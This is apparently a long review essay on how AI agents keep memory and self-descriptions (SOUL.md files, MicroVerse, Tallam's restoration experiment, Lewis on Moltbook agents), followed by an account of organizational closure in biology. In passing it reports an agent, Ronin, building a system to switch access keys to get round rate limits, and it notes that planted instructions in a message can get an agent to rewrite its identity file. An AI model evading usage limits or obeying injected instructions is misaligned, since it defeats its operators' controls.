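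Agents that stored everything did worse than agents that stored nothing new. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to "experience-following". The more a new task resembles a stored one, the more the agent's output resembles the stored output, even when that output was wrong. The agent then stores the new output and can retrieve it for later tasks.

To isolate the effect of errors, the researchers reran the driving agent and replaced the solutions it retrieved with correct ones. The agent immediately did better. Its lead over the uncorrected version grew during the run when it stored everything or whatever the language model approved. The researchers also planted errors in the starting examples and didn't let the agent add new ones. Its performance fell sharply within 500 tasks.

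Deletion helped when the judge was reliable. The hospital agent did best, getting 42.9% right, when the researchers combined the deletion rule in the table with another that removes rarely used records. It finished with 248 records, while the agent that kept everything had 2,411 and got 13.0% right. When a language model was the judge, deletion made two of the three agents worse, because the model sometimes threw out good examples. Most of these experiments used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably judge better. But an agent at work has no answer key, and when it judges its own solution it may repeat the mistakes it made in producing it.

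### Comparing ways of keeping a store

Zhou and colleagues compared 12 memory systems on 11 datasets, and none was best on every dataset. Upkeep had the clearest effect on questions about facts that had changed over time. On these questions, the best system, Zep, included the correct phrase in 44.4% of its answers, compared with 20.0% for a model that was simply given the long history. Letta scored 17.8% and Mem0 15.6%, even though both have a model manage the memory through tool calls.

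Zep keeps outdated facts but dates them and marks them as no longer valid, so the system can identify the current value and still answer questions about the past. *PACMI* takes a related approach and records which memories depend on which evidence, so that when one fact changes, the system can flag others that depend on it. Labeling stale facts may therefore work better than deleting them.

Such bookkeeping is slow. Zep took 155.1 seconds per question, including time spent building its memory, while LightMem took 3.67 seconds but scored a little over half as high on a combined measure of answer quality. Zhou and colleagues conclude that upkeep is most efficient when each new entry changes only a small part of the store. Another system, MemoryOS, scored 23.2 on LoCoMo with its normal settings but 20.6 when it waited longer to move recent material into its long-term store. Stronger language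 models raised scores but hardly changed which memory systems did best.

*MemConflict* (Tao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on conflicting information. It simulated 12 users, each with about 52 sessions of conversation, and planted three kinds of conflict. In an update, a fact about the user changes. In a false contradiction, a later remark conflicts with a fact that hasn't changed. In a conditional conflict, two preferences are both true but apply in different circumstances. The table shows the percentage of questions each system answered correctly.

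| System | Updates | False contradictions | Conditional preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 37.9 | 43.8 | 84.5 |
| Letta | 39.6 | 22.2 | 84.4 |
| A-Mem | 36.0 | 26.4 | 71.2 |
| Mem0 | 12.2 | 19.4 | 76.7 |
| Memobase | 40.6 | 41.7 | 24.3 |
| LangMem | 49.7 | 19.4 | 15.6 |

LangMem was best at accepting true updates but tied for worst at resisting false ones. MemOS did best overall, though one of Tao's co-authors works for MemTensor, the company that develops it. When the researchers asked directly whether the history contained a contradiction, no system recognized more than about a quarter of the contradictions. Memobase recognized only 7%, so it answered many of the false contradictions correctly without showing any sign that it had detected the conflict.

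All six systems got worse when the researchers padded the histories with unrelated conversation or put more sessions between the conflicting statements. In most of the errors, the search failed to return the right memory. In others, it returned the right memory but the model still answered incorrectly.

None of these failures stopped an agent from running. The hospital agent with 2,411 records kept writing code for each new question and got most of the answers wrong. Waites describes a chatbot whose user mentions a gambling problem and then talks about sports for four hours. Compaction keeps the sports talk and drops the gambling problem, and the chatbot then gives betting tips when asked. Unlike a failing organ, which endangers the animal it belongs to, a badly kept store makes an agent less accurate and consistent but doesn't stop the harness from calling the model.

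## Files in which an agent describes itself

Most of the notes discussed so far are about customers, users or code, but some agents also keep notes about their own character, values and goals. If an agent maintains itself in any sense by editing its memory, these notes are a likely place to find the self it maintains.

### What makes a text identity-bearing

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Synergy*, describe an agent whose long-term memory has eight types of entry: self, user, relationship, preference, asset, insight, knowledge and general. They call the first four especially "identity-bearing" because they record the agent's persona, the person it works for, their relationship and the agent's stable tendencies. The agent keeps records of which past strategies worked in a separate store. Nie and colleagues think these records influence what the agent does but don't define who it is. At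 intervals, the agent also runs a hidden routine to reflect, plan and organize its knowledge. They call this work "self-maintenance", using the term much more loosely than enactivists do.

A narrower definition of "identity-bearing" is more useful here. A stored text is identity-bearing if it meets three conditions:

- The harness loads it in every session.
- Its subject is the agent itself.
- Changing it changes the agent's conduct.

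The note about Acme Corp fails the first two criteria, since the agent has to open the file and the note is about a customer. A list of installed tools may load every time, but it fails the second because it describes the computer. A public profile that never enters the agent's context window fails the first and third.

Menon (2026), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, drops the second condition and defines an "identity anchor" as any lasting data structure whose survival is enough to preserve recognizable parts of an agent's behavior. A plain log of conversations could qualify. Menon draws on the neurologist Oliver Sacks's account of Jimmie G., a patient who could not form new memories but kept his skills and his emotional response to music. Menon argues that an agent with a single store has no such backup, so deleting the store destroys its identity completely. That overstates the loss.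 The agent would lose whatever distinguished it from other agents running on the same model, but the weights would still give it its skills and the model's default manner.

Experimenters can test whether a text changes an agent's conduct. In *Measuring What Persists*, Tanner (2026) tested Ada, an agent that receives an identity document called the Card in every session. The Card lists eleven values, describes Ada's voice and gives sample answers. Tanner sampled 200 answers to one question with the Card and 200 without it. The answers with the Card had 55 different versions of the first ten tokens, while those without it all began the same way. The Card clearly affected the output, but the variety of opening words is a shallow measure of character, and Tanner tested only one agent. The Card's influence also appeared to fade as the context window filled up, but Tanner traced this to the filler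 text, which repeated a single passage. With varied filler, there was no measurable drift up to 150,000 tokens.

### OpenClaw's files and who writes them

OpenClaw is an open-source program that connects messaging apps such as WhatsApp to an AI agent on the user's computer or a rented server. It stores the agent's character and memory in ordinary text files. The table combines descriptions from OpenClaw's documentation and NVIDIA's *Workspace Files*, a guide to running the program in an isolated environment.

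| File | Contents | How it gets written |
|---|---|---|
| `SOUL.md` | Persona, tone and boundaries | Starts from a template; the user or the agent edits it |
| `IDENTITY.md` | Name, "vibe" and emoji | Created or updated in a setup routine called the "bootstrap ritual" |
| `MEMORY.md` | Long-term knowledge distilled from daily notes | The agent selects and updates the entries |

`SOUL.md` most clearly fits the definition of an identity-bearing text. `IDENTITY.md` is also about the agent, but changing an emoji in it has little effect on what the agent does. `MEMORY.md` is only partly about the agent, because most of what an agent learns in a day concerns its user and its work. `AGENTS.md` holds operating instructions, including how to use memory.

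These files are all plain text. The agent can edit any of them, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by Bau Lab, a research group at Northeastern University that runs several such agents. The group's agents keep daily logs and periodically copy the important parts into `MEMORY.md`.

It is harder to say who writes `SOUL.md`. OpenClaw's developers supply the first text, the *SOUL.md template*, which begins "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone" and tells the agent to have opinions and skip pleasantries. According to the unofficial OpenClaw Launchpad's *OpenClaw SOUL.md Guide*, the template ends by telling the agent that the file is "yours to evolve" and that it should tell the user about any change.

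Users can also have the agent make changes that they have chosen. OpenClaw's documentation includes a prompt for users to paste into the chat, instructing the agent to read its `SOUL.md` and rewrite it with strong opinions, no corporate-sounding rules and permission to swear when swearing works. The agent makes the edit, but the prompt dictates nearly all of it. The edit history would look the same if the agent had made the change unprompted, so a rewritten self-description is weak evidence of curation unless the instructions that preceded it are also known.

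Some designs have the agent write its memory but leave its identity to the user. Hermes Agent, from the company Nous Research, also has a `SOUL.md` and a `MEMORY.md`. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* lists the user as the writer of `SOUL.md` and the agent as the writer of `MEMORY.md`. This division is not necessarily enforced, since an agent with general file tools might still be able to edit `SOUL.md`. The user can also require approval before the agent saves a memory. Hermes copies both files into the prompt only at the start of a session, so a saved change doesn't affect the standing prompt until the next session.

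Menon's program, soul.py, separates the files in a similar way but leaves the agent less to decide. People can edit the identity file, and software automatically adds every exchange to the memory log.

*Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, in a design that nobody has yet built. The agent would have a detailed model of its own identity, goals, abilities and history. Its identity and permissions would come from digitally signed records, and its abilities from test results. The language model could summarize these records, but only services outside its control could write the official entries. Yang's rationale is that an agent's claim about itself isn't reliable just because the agent made it. Developers can already protect a persona in a similar way with Letta's read-only memory blocks.

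### Twenty-five agents that could revise themselves

In *MICROVERSE*, Ng, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave each agent two profiles, one fixed and one it could edit. They placed 25 agents in a simulated desert, a grid of 50 by 50 cells without enough water for everyone. An agent that ran out of water died. All the agents ran on the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, but each had its own character. Four were "deeply helpful", seven were "ruthless" and the rest were in between. A profile listed the character's values, moral boundaries, personality and goals. Sela, for example, is a teacher looking for her scattered pupils, whose boundaries include not letting a child go thirsty for her own comfort. Mire, a ruthless character, starts with no boundaries.

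On every turn the model sees the original profile, which never changes, and the current profile, which starts as a copy of it. It then takes one action, such as moving, trading or attacking, and can record a memory with an importance score from 1 (something trivial, such as an empty cell) to 10 (betraying or upholding a central value). When the scores of new memories add up to a set threshold, the software prompts the model to reflect on the most important ones and decide whether to revise its current profile, with a note that most reflections change nothing.

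With a threshold of 40, four memories scored 10 would trigger a reflection, and so would eight scored 5. The researchers tried three thresholds in runs of 40 turns. With the highest, 150, an agent that recorded one memory every turn would need an average score of 3.75 to reflect once. The model assigns the scores, so it influences how soon it can revise its profile, but the researchers set the threshold.

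| Threshold | Revisions | Average turn of first revision | Survivors out of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 18.6 | 12 |
| 80 | 2 | 27.0 | 17 |
| 150 | 1 | 35.0 | 10 |

Each revision came from a different agent. The pattern mainly confirms that the threshold works as designed, since agents that reflect less often have fewer chances to revise. With only one run at each threshold and only eight of the 75 profiles changed, there is too little data to show whether frequent reflection also changes what agents write about themselves.

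Most of the data on the content of the revisions comes from an earlier set of nine runs, which lasted up to 300 turns and used a threshold of 60. Agents added 111 moral boundaries in these runs. Ng and colleagues sorted them by theme, and the largest group, 27 boundaries (24%), concerned self-deception, which the reflection prompt never mentions. Sela added "I will not lie to myself about why I am afraid." Seraveth, an exiled negotiator, added "I will not rationalize inaction as strategy."

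The longest sequence of revisions came from Hale, a water trader whose original profile calls him "constitutionally allergic to charity". In one run Hale's agent revised its profile five times without completing a trade. It coined the term "search-theater" for appearing to search without searching effectively, and its final profile described Hale as capable of self-deception. In six of the other runs Hale died before reflecting, so the published revisions come only from agents that lived long enough to make them.

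The experiment had no control group of agents without an assigned persona, so it can't support reading these lines as lessons the characters learned in the desert. Claude's training encourages honesty, and that alone might produce resolutions against self-deception. Showing the model an original self and a current self might suggest that a change is expected, and a story about survival in a desert might call up familiar moral language. If agents without personas added the same boundaries, we would learn from the lines about the model and the prompts, and very little about Sela or Hale. Ng and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to run the control. They also note that they chose the themes after seeing the data and that no independent raters checked them.

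Raw counts can also overstate moral improvement. In one run where water was plentiful by the simulation's standards, the ruthless agents gained nine boundaries overall. After the researchers merged close paraphrases and sorted the rest, they found a net gain of one boundary that protects others.

The simulation doesn't enforce the boundaries, and the researchers haven't tested whether an agent that adds one then respects it. MicroVerse therefore shows that agents will sometimes rewrite a text about themselves that loads on every turn, but not that the new text changes what they do.

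### Restoring the description but keeping the memories

*Layered Mutability* (Tallam, 2026) reports an experiment that measured how a self-description affects an agent's answers. Tallam compares such a file to a constitution. A person can resolve to be bolder and stay timid for years, but if an agent's description loads in every session, editing the file may change the agent's behavior at once. The experiment tested whether undoing the edit would also undo the change in behavior after the agent had gathered memories in between.

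The original description called for careful, thorough answers that were open about uncertainty, while the edited one called for concise, decisive answers with few caveats. With the edited description in place, the agent received five prompts from a user who wanted speed. In one, the user said that the team hated long analysis, and in another, that the team rewarded people who moved quickly. The system selected which of these exchanges to store.

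Tallam then compared four conditions on five tasks that required a judgment from incomplete information, such as whether to release a software fix after only a quick test. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the answers, and a single judge model, GPT-4.1, scored them from 1 to 7. The "decisive style" column shows how closely the answers fit the edited description.

| Condition | Decisive style | Preference for action | Thoroughness | Fit with current description |
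|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original description, no memories | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, no memories | 7.0 | 6.0 | 4.4 | 7.0 |
| Edited description, with memories | 7.0 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 7.0 |
| Original description restored, with memories | 5.4 | 5.2 | 4.0 | 3.6 |

The first two rows differ only in a short paragraph of self-description, and the score for decisive style rose from 2.0 to 7.0. This is direct evidence that such text can meet the third condition for being identity-bearing.

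In the last row the original paragraph was back, but the old behavior had only partly returned. Tallam expresses this as a hysteresis ratio, after the term for a system whose present state depends on its history. The numerator is the change that remained after the description was restored, and the denominator is the full change before that:

$$\hat{H} = \frac{5.4 - 2.0}{7.0 - 2.0} = \frac{3.4}{5.0} = 0.68$$

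A ratio of 0 would mean that restoring the description fully restored the behavior, and a ratio of 1 that it had no effect. About two thirds of the shift remained. The agent also no longer matched its own description, scoring 3.6 for fit, while every other condition scored 7.0.

The context window contained a paragraph calling for care and stored notes that the team wanted quick answers, and both affected the output. Someone who inspected only the self-description would have concluded that the agent was back to normal.

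The ratio doesn't show, however, that a former character persisted in the agent's memory. The memories recorded what a user wanted, and a careful agent might well give shorter answers to a team that had asked for them. To separate the two explanations, the study would have needed to give the same five prompts to an agent with the original description. If that agent had also scored 5.4, the time spent under the edited description would have made no difference.

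The 0.68 ratio is also fragile. With five tasks, a one-point change in one answer's score changes the ratio by 0.04. If the judge had scored every answer in the last condition one point lower, the ratio would have been 0.48. The result also depends on the measure used, since the same calculation gives 0.65 for preference for action and 0.94 for thoroughness. Because 7.0 is the top of the scale, the decisive-style score couldn't show any further effect of the memories while the edited description was in place. Tallam calls the experiment a narrow proof of concept. It shows that restoring a self-description can fail to restore an agent's behavior, but 0.68 isn't a reliable estimate of how much of the change usually remains.

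Even that modest finding makes it harder to locate the agent's identity in one file. The stored notes were about the user, so they aren't identity-bearing in the narrow sense, but they influenced the agent's conduct strongly enough to compete with the identity-bearing text. Nie and colleagues' broader category, which includes memories of the user and of preferences, would cover them. An agent that carefully maintained its `SOUL.md` but neglected everything else could still change a great deal.

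### Lewis's case for a loop without a self

In these systems a model reads a description of an agent, produces that agent's behavior and sometimes rewrites the description. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, argues that nobody needs to posit a self to explain this loop. Lewis, a philosopher at Southern Illinois University, sets aside the question of consciousness and proposes a property called autoreflection, which observers can look for in what a system writes and does. A system has it if it meets four criteria:

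- **Situated awareness:** it identifies itself as operating in an environment that acts on it.
- **Architectural congruence:** it can describe parts of its own architecture, rules, abilities or limits.
- **Analysis from architecture:** it can use those descriptions as evidence about its own state.
- **Incorporation and expansion:** it can act on its conclusions and take the responses back into its system.

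An ordinary thermometer that sends a reading of 45°C to a phone is only reporting. Lewis imagines an autoreflective thermometer, which would work out that sunlight can't explain such a reading at midnight in winter. It would then check with the smoke detector, update its estimate and activate a fireproof layer around its casing.

Lewis drew evidence from Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that opened on January 28, 2026. Many of its users were OpenClaw agents. The dataset covers the site's first twelve days and contains 290,251 posts and about 1.8 million comments. People could pose as agents, so Lewis picked three accounts whose timing no human typist could match. One of them, eudaemon_0, posted two comments of more than 700 characters each less than a millisecond apart.

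eudaemon_0 wrote mostly about security. Another agent, AI-Noon, had introduced the site to the isnad, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars examine to judge whether a saying of the Prophet is authentic. eudaemon_0 adopted the idea as a way to check who had written and reviewed the add-on programs that agents install. A third agent then asked how it could verify the isnad of its own `SOUL.md` and `MEMORY.md`. When yet another account announced that eudaemon_0 had merged with its protocol, eudaemon_0 publicly denied it.

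The second agent, Ronin, showed little patience for philosophy and treated memory loss as a file management problem. It recommended choosing what to keep before the context window fills up, rather than leaving that to automatic summarization. After hitting limits on how often it could call its model, it reported building a system to switch between access keys.

The third, void_watcher, published an artificial language with four words for "I". The words refer to the current session, one of several sessions running at once, the weights, and a self reconstructed from a summary. Other agents suggested improvements, and void_watcher promised to consider them for a second version, which never appeared.

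Lewis concludes that all three agents meet the four criteria. The evidence is good for the first two criteria and weaker for the fourth. Because eudaemon_0 kept using the borrowed vocabulary across sessions, Lewis infers that the agent had stored it. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from the agent's public posts, not its files. Ronin's own report is the only evidence for its key-switching system.

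The timing rules out a person typing the comments, but a person could still have told the agent what sort of character to be. Lewis also argues that the agents' accurate remarks about Moltbook must have come from their context windows, since the site was newer than the models' training data. That holds for Moltbook itself, but the models could have learned about context windows and memory files in general during training. Agents also read in OpenClaw's templates that they are "becoming someone", which encourages this kind of writing.

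Lewis argues against positing a self because of how the agents are built. `SOUL.md` sits on the user's disk, while the model may run in a distant data center, on different hardware from one call to the next. An attacker who plants instructions in a message can get the agent to rewrite the file. Talk of self-reflection normally assumes a bounded self that does the reflecting, and Lewis finds no such boundary here. The agent runs in the familiar loop where a model's output returns as input, in this case through files, public posts and other agents' replies. Each "I" the agent writes becomes part of the input for what follows, and explaining this doesn't require an inner observer.

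### Could the loop itself be a minimal self?

The same facts can support the opposite conclusion. Lewis cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who describes the human "I" as a "strange loop". On this account, people form a symbol of themselves through their dealings with the world, and that symbol then helps steer their actions. If a human self is no more than that, an agent whose stored self-description steers its actions, including its next edit to that description, might have a minimal self, with no further observer inside the loop. eudaemon_0's denial of the merger fits this reading, since the agent rejected a false description of itself and continued under its own.

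This view can accommodate parts that are physically far apart. A minimal self of this kind would consist of parts that affect one another in the right way, and a file in one country can affect a model's output in another. Tallam's results are harder to reconcile with it. The self-description did influence the agent's conduct, but so did notes about what a user wanted, and the two favored different behavior. A defender would have to say that the minimal self includes those notes as well, or that it only partly controlled the agent's conduct.

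The view may also be too broad, since it could attribute a self to a text editor that shapes its own later runs by saving its window size on closing and reading it on opening. One can exclude the editor by requiring that the system describe itself and draw conclusions from the description, but those are Lewis's second and third criteria. Both sides would then identify much the same systems from much the same evidence, and would disagree mainly about whether the word "self" adds anything.

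It would add something if the loop affected whether it continues at all. An edit to `SOUL.md` affects what later sessions are like, but whether they happen depends mostly on the harness that starts them and the person who pays for them. Ronin made the same point in a post about its usage limits, calling its user's bank account "the hard constraint on your cognition".

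## Organizational closure: parts that maintain one another

Unlike an agent that edits its self-description, a living cell does much to determine whether it continues to exist. It builds the parts that keep it alive, and those parts help build one another. Theorists of biology call this organizational closure. The idea is more than two centuries old, but it remained imprecise until *Biological organisation as closure of constraints* (Montévil and Mossio, 2015) gave it a formal definition that researchers can apply to one part at a time.

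### From Kant to Kauffman

In the *Critique of Judgement* (1790), Immanuel Kant described an organism as a thing whose parts produce one another and so produce the whole. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, read this as separating organisms from artifacts. A knife's purpose comes from whoever designed or uses it, and that purpose isn't to keep the knife in existence. An organism, however, at least partly causes its own existence. Kant could not reconcile this with a physics of purposeless mechanical laws.

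By the mid-twentieth century, biologists knew that organisms are open systems, which survive only while matter and energy flow through them. Jean Piaget argued in 1967 that any lasting system must also be closed in some respect. As Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) recount in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Piaget saw no conflict between openness and closure because they belong to different levels. Food and waste cross the organism's boundary, while the processes that rebuild its parts form a network that loops back on itself.

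In the early 1970s, Maturana and Varela developed the theory of autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produce the components that make up the network. Such a system maintains its own organization, not just a temperature or a concentration. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, illustrated the idea with a computer simulation of a minimal case. But as Rubin and colleagues point out, the system in that model didn't produce its own essential catalysts, which came from outside. Montévil and Mossio object more generally that the theory doesn't specify which constituents form the closed network, or how that network relates to the flow of matter and energy, so it is hard to say how a cell differs from any other cycle in nature.

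The mathematical biologist Robert Rosen distinguished material causes from efficient causes. When an enzyme turns one substance into another, the starting substance is the material cause of the product, and the enzyme, which brings the change about, is the efficient cause. Something must have made the enzyme, and something must have made its maker, and this regress would continue endlessly unless something ended it. Rosen held that an organism's own organization ends it, because organisms, and only organisms, are "closed to efficient causation", meaning that they themselves produce everything within them that acts as an efficient cause. Montévil and Mossio build on this idea but find it too abstract for a researcher to work out from it what to look for in an actual cell.

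Rosen also concluded that no computer program could fully simulate such a system, which is still disputed. In 2009, Mossio and two co-workers published a computable model of Rosen's closure. Rubin and colleagues reply that the model works only if computations are allowed to run forever, and that Rosen was right if they must finish. Montévil and Mossio's definitions don't mention computability, so this dispute doesn't affect them.

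Stuart Kauffman, a theoretical biologist, described networks of molecules in which each molecule either arrives as food or forms in a reaction that some member of the network speeds up. He later added an account of the energy involved, using the chemist Peter Atkins's definition of work as a constrained release of energy. Burning fuel can push a piston, for example, when a cylinder keeps the hot gas from expanding in all directions. An engine's cylinder is made in a factory, but a cell uses some of its work to build and repair the structures that channel energy into work, forming a cycle of work and constraints.

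### Processes and constraints

Montévil and Mossio join Rosen's distinction to Kauffman's cycle. They separate processes, in which something is transformed, consumed or produced, from constraints, which shape a process and come through it unchanged. Let $A \to B$ be a process in which A becomes B, and let $A_C \to B_C$ be the same process under the influence of some object C. Then C is a constraint on the process at a time scale $\tau$ if it meets two conditions:

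- It makes a difference: at $\tau$, the outcome B is different with C's influence than without it.
- It is conserved: at $\tau$, the process leaves unchanged those features of C that make the difference.

Blood vessels meet both conditions. They carry oxygen to the neighborhood of every cell, whereas without them it would spread through the body by diffusion. In *Closure of Constraints and the Individuation of Causal Systems in Biology*, El-Hani, Coutinho and Leite (2025) say that a human body contains about 5.6 liters of blood, which circulates three times a minute. The relevant time scale is therefore about 20 seconds, and the layout of the vessels doesn't change in that time. It changes over longer periods as new vessels grow, but that has no bearing on their role in carrying oxygen.

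Something is a constraint only in relation to a particular process and time scale. For example, ATP, the molecule that carries energy around a cell, isn't a constraint on a reaction it powers, because the reaction uses it up. But it is a constraint on the longer process that carries energy from the breakdown of sugar to that reaction, because the ATP is back in its original form by the end of that process.

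A constraint can't supply matter or energy to the process, since doing so would deplete the constraint. Montévil and Mossio argue that this holds even for the heart, which sets the blood in motion. The energy comes from chemicals in the heart's muscle cells, which turn partly into waste with each beat. In their account, the constraint is the heart's architecture (its fibers, chambers and conducting tissue), which directs this energy into a push and stays practically unchanged over a single beat.

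A constraint usually enables only what is already physically possible. For example, a reaction that an enzyme speeds up could happen without the enzyme, but it might take centuries.

### An enzyme and the parts that replace it

Constraints wear out over longer periods, and something has to repair or replace them. Montévil and Mossio say that a constraint $C_1$ depends on a constraint $C_2$ when $C_2$, at its own time scale $\tau_2$, acts on a process that produces features $C_1$ needs to act as a constraint at time scale $\tau_1$.

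A bacterium that feeds on lactose, the sugar in milk, uses the enzyme lactase to split it into two simpler sugars. If one split takes, say, a thousandth of a second, then within that time the enzyme binds to the lactose, changes shape, releases the products and returns to its initial form. Because lactase is the same at the end of the reaction as at the start, it is a constraint on the splitting of lactose at the scale of a thousandth of a second.

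Suppose also that a lactase molecule lasts ten hours before it falls apart. In that time it could split 36 million molecules of lactose, and then the cell needs a new one. Building one takes, say, a minute. A ribosome, the cell's machine for making proteins, moves along a strand of messenger RNA and joins amino acids in the order the strand specifies. The amino acids become part of the enzyme, so they are material for the process. The ribosome and the messenger RNA shape the process without being used up, so at the scale of a minute they are constraints, and lactase, the product, depends on both.

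This chain becomes a loop because messenger RNA and ribosomes wear out too, and the cell replaces them with the help of another enzyme, RNA polymerase, which ribosomes build.

| Constraint | Process it acts on | Constraints that help to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Lactase | Lactose splits into simpler sugars | Ribosomes, messenger RNA |
| Messenger RNA | Amino acids join in a particular order | RNA polymerase |
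| RNA polymerase | The building blocks of RNA join into strands | Ribosomes, messenger RNA |
| Ribosome | Amino acids join into proteins | RNA polymerase, messenger RNA, other ribosomes |

With an arrow for "helps to produce", the shortest loop is

$$\text{RNA polymerase} \Rightarrow \text{messenger RNA} \Rightarrow \text{RNA polymerase}$$

A real cell has many more parts, including its genes and membrane, and most belong to several loops at once.

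Lactase's place in this network is less obvious because it doesn't appear in the last column. But while the bacterium lives on lactose, the sugars that lactase releases supply energy and raw material for all the other parts, through many intermediate steps.

### The definition of closure

Because of cases like this, Montévil and Mossio distinguish direct from indirect dependence. One constraint depends directly on a second if the second acts on the last step in producing a feature the first needs. In cells with a nucleus, for example, a new protein goes through further processing after a ribosome assembles it. The protein's final shape depends directly on the constraints that act on this processing and only indirectly on messenger RNA, while the number of copies depends directly on messenger RNA.

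A set of constraints realizes closure if each constraint in it meets two conditions:

- It depends directly on at least one other constraint in the set.
- At least one other constraint in the set depends on it, directly or indirectly.

Strict closure also requires that the set cannot be divided into two sets that are each closed. Otherwise, two bacteria that don't interact would count as one system.

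Montévil and Mossio illustrate the definition with five constraints. Three of them form a loop:

$$C_2 \Rightarrow C_4 \Rightarrow C_3 \Rightarrow C_2$$

$C_2$, $C_3$ and $C_4$ are the closed set because only they both depend on and support others of the five. $C_1$ depends on another but supports none, and $C_5$ supports another but depends on none.

Closure in the strict sense requires direct dependence. In a group where some people hunt and others cook, everyone depends on everyone else, but the catch feeds the group only after the cooks have prepared it. The dependence on hunting is therefore probably indirect, so the group wouldn't be a single closed system in the strict sense. Montévil and Mossio think that something as integrated as an organism needs each of its parts to be under the close control of other parts. They acknowledge that they give no theoretical justification for this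 requirement, so someone who wanted to include looser systems could reasonably question it.

Closure also has to combine different time scales. Lactase acts in a thousandth of a second, and the constraints that produce it act over a minute. If every constraint depended on a slower one, the chain of dependencies would never return to its start, so at least one constraint in the loop must depend on a faster one. Montévil and Mossio give the example of alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme that acts on the slow hardening of bone. The body makes the enzyme faster than bone hardens, so it has to keep making the enzyme for the effect to last.

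For the same reason, closure cannot be observed at a single moment. In an adult mammal, the relevant time scales range from a fraction of a second, for fast nerve signals, to a substantial part of the animal's life, for the upkeep of bone. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, go further and treat this range of time scales as essential to closure, since constraints act, decay and regenerate at different speeds.

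### What closure leaves outside

An organizationally closed system must still be open to matter and energy. Bich (2024), in *Biological Organization*, traces glucose through a mammal. The gut absorbs it from food, the blood distributes it, and cells take it in and burn or store it. Glucose passes through the body and is not part of the closed set, which consists of the constraints on its path, such as the digestive tract, the blood vessels, the transporters in cell membranes and the enzymes in liver, muscle and fat. The body makes and maintains all of these constraints using energy from glucose, so without food the animal would lose its closure and die.

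A system can also realize closure without making every constraint it uses. A hermit crab's shell protects it, but a snail made the shell. The crab still realizes closure because its muscles, gills and nerves maintain one another, and the shell is not a member of that set. $C_5$ has the same status in the five-constraint example. El-Hani and colleagues describe $C_1$ and $C_5$ as the points where the closed system connects with others. To show that something lacks closure, one has to show that it contains no set of constraints that maintain one another, not just that it relies on an outside constraint.

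Closure therefore gives a way to decide where a system ends. Everything in the closed set belongs to the system, and all other constraints belong to its environment, even those inside its physical boundary. Montévil and Mossio apply "closure" only to the largest set of mutually dependent constraints in the available description. The heart and lungs depend on each other, but they don't form a separate closed system because both belong to the larger set that makes up the animal. Likewise, the loop between RNA polymerase and messenger RNA is only part of a bacterium's closure.

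This rule can't separate two organisms that need each other to live. If each of two cells makes something the other needs, the largest closed set includes both, and neither cell counts as closed on its own. Montévil and Mossio suggest measuring how tightly the dependencies cluster in space. As a small volume inside one cell expands, the number of dependencies it includes rises quickly until it contains the whole cell, levels off at the edge, and rises again when it reaches the other cell. On this measure, integration is a matter of degree, and a single bacterium would probably score higher than a film of bacteria on a surface. They call the proposal preliminary and haven't applied it to a real organism.

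Different researchers might also identify different closed sets in the same system. Bich reports an objection by Cusimano and Sterner (2020), who doubt that there is one agreed way to identify constraints. If the choice of constraints depends on what a researcher wants to explain, so does the verdict on closure. ATP gives the objection some support, because whether it counts as a constraint depends on where one takes the process to begin and end. The objection matters more for a system with only a few parts than for a bacterium, whose dependencies are so numerous that redrawing a few processes would hardly break the network.

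### Things that fall short of closure

Many familiar systems have some of the ingredients of closure. The table shows what four of them have and what they lack.

| System | What it has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Inclined plane | A constraint: the slope directs a rolling ball and stays the same | The rolling does nothing to make or repair the slope |
| Thermostat | Several constraints in a loop that keeps the temperature steady | No part makes or repairs another part |
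| Candle flame | A constraint that helps to keep itself going | A second constraint that depends on the flame and also maintains it |
| Water cycle | Processes that form a circle | Stages that act as constraints on one another |

The flame comes closest. Its heat vaporizes wax and draws in fresh air, and the burning wax produces more heat. Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013), in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, class flames and hurricanes with Bénard cells, the patterns that form in a layer of liquid heated from below. Past a certain temperature difference, the random motion of the molecules gives way to a pattern in which billions rotate together. This pattern draws in neighboring molecules, which helps maintain the flow that sustains it.

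Mossio and colleagues call this a minimal form of self-maintenance but not closure, because it has only one constraint, and closure needs a network in which each constraint depends on another. A candle's wick also shapes the flame, but the flame slowly destroys the wick rather than making it.

Mossio and Bich report that theorists disagree about whether structures like the flame constrain themselves, and they leave the question open for future research. In a later book, Bich emphasizes that hurricanes and whirlwinds don't produce their own components. The answer affects how common self-maintenance is in nature, and some critics think that closure itself is too common to single out living things.

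The water cycle fails for a different reason. Its stages are the material of the process, so they don't meet the condition that a constraint must be conserved. Clouds produce rain, rain feeds springs and rivers, rivers fill lakes, and water evaporates from the lakes to form clouds. Because each stage contributes to the next, they can look like parts that maintain one another. But a constraint shapes a process and comes through it unchanged, while the rain turns into the river. Things outside the cycle, such as the ground and the sun, do shape it, but the cycle doesn't produce them.

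Toepfer (2012) nevertheless puts cycles of this kind in the same category as organisms because their parts depend on one another. Mossio and Bich object that this misses a basic difference between physical cycles and living organization. Their argument holds for the water cycle considered alone. They exclude from it ecosystems and climate systems that include organisms, since these might maintain some of their own constraints.

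### Feedback and operational closure

A thermostat measures the temperature of a room, compares it with a value the user has set, and turns a heater on or off. This is a feedback loop, in which the result of an action influences the next action. Cells contain such loops too. In one common arrangement, the final product of a series of reactions binds to and inhibits the enzyme that starts the series. When the product is plentiful, the enzyme slows down, so the cell doesn't accumulate more than it needs.

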